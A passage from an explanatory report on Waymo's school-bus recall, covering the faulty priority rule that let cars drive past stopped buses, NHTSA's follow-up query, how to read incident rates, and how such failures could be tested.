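Waymo filed the recall on 10 December. Its account of the cause, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, describes a decision rule that engineers had designed to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A car could stop for a bus, then drive on to clear the road because its software calculated that it might be in the bus's way. More pictures of school buses would not have corrected this, because the car had already recognised the bus. It needed a rule that stopping for the stop arm takes priority over keeping out of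 the bus's way.

This explanation may not cover every case. The recall applies to software released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November, but Atlanta's count starts in May. If the May case involved an earlier release, the fault described in the recall can't have caused it.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to RTTNews' *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Effectiveness Of Waymo School Bus Recall* (2026). Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's finding that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the remedy date.

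The agency has not said why, and determining the causes is one purpose of the query. The old rule may still apply in some situations, the update may have left a different fault in place, or the cars may sometimes fail to recognise the lights. In at least one case after the update, in Austin in January 2026, the remote operator gave a wrong answer, as described earlier.

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them happened after it. For example, if 20 incidents happened in the three months before the update and 30 in the twelve months after, 60% would have come after it, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 6.7 to 2.5. To calculate the real rate, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars encountered in each period.

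Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Austin alone had counted 20 in less than four months, so about five months of term time without one would be very unlikely if nothing had changed. This suggests that the cars improved after March, unless they drove less near school buses or the authorities issued fewer citations for the same behaviour. It also suggests that the November 2025 update was not enough by itself.

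Developers can keep every recorded incident as a permanent test and run all of them on each new software version to stop old failures from coming back. A few dozen recordings are too few to show that a failure is rare, because a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure to be 95% confident that a car passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses. World models could generate many variations of these encounters, such as a stop arm half hidden by a lorry, provided that the car behaves in simulation as it does on the road. The tests would also have to include the remote operators, because a simulation of the car alone would have missed the remote operator's wrong answer in January.
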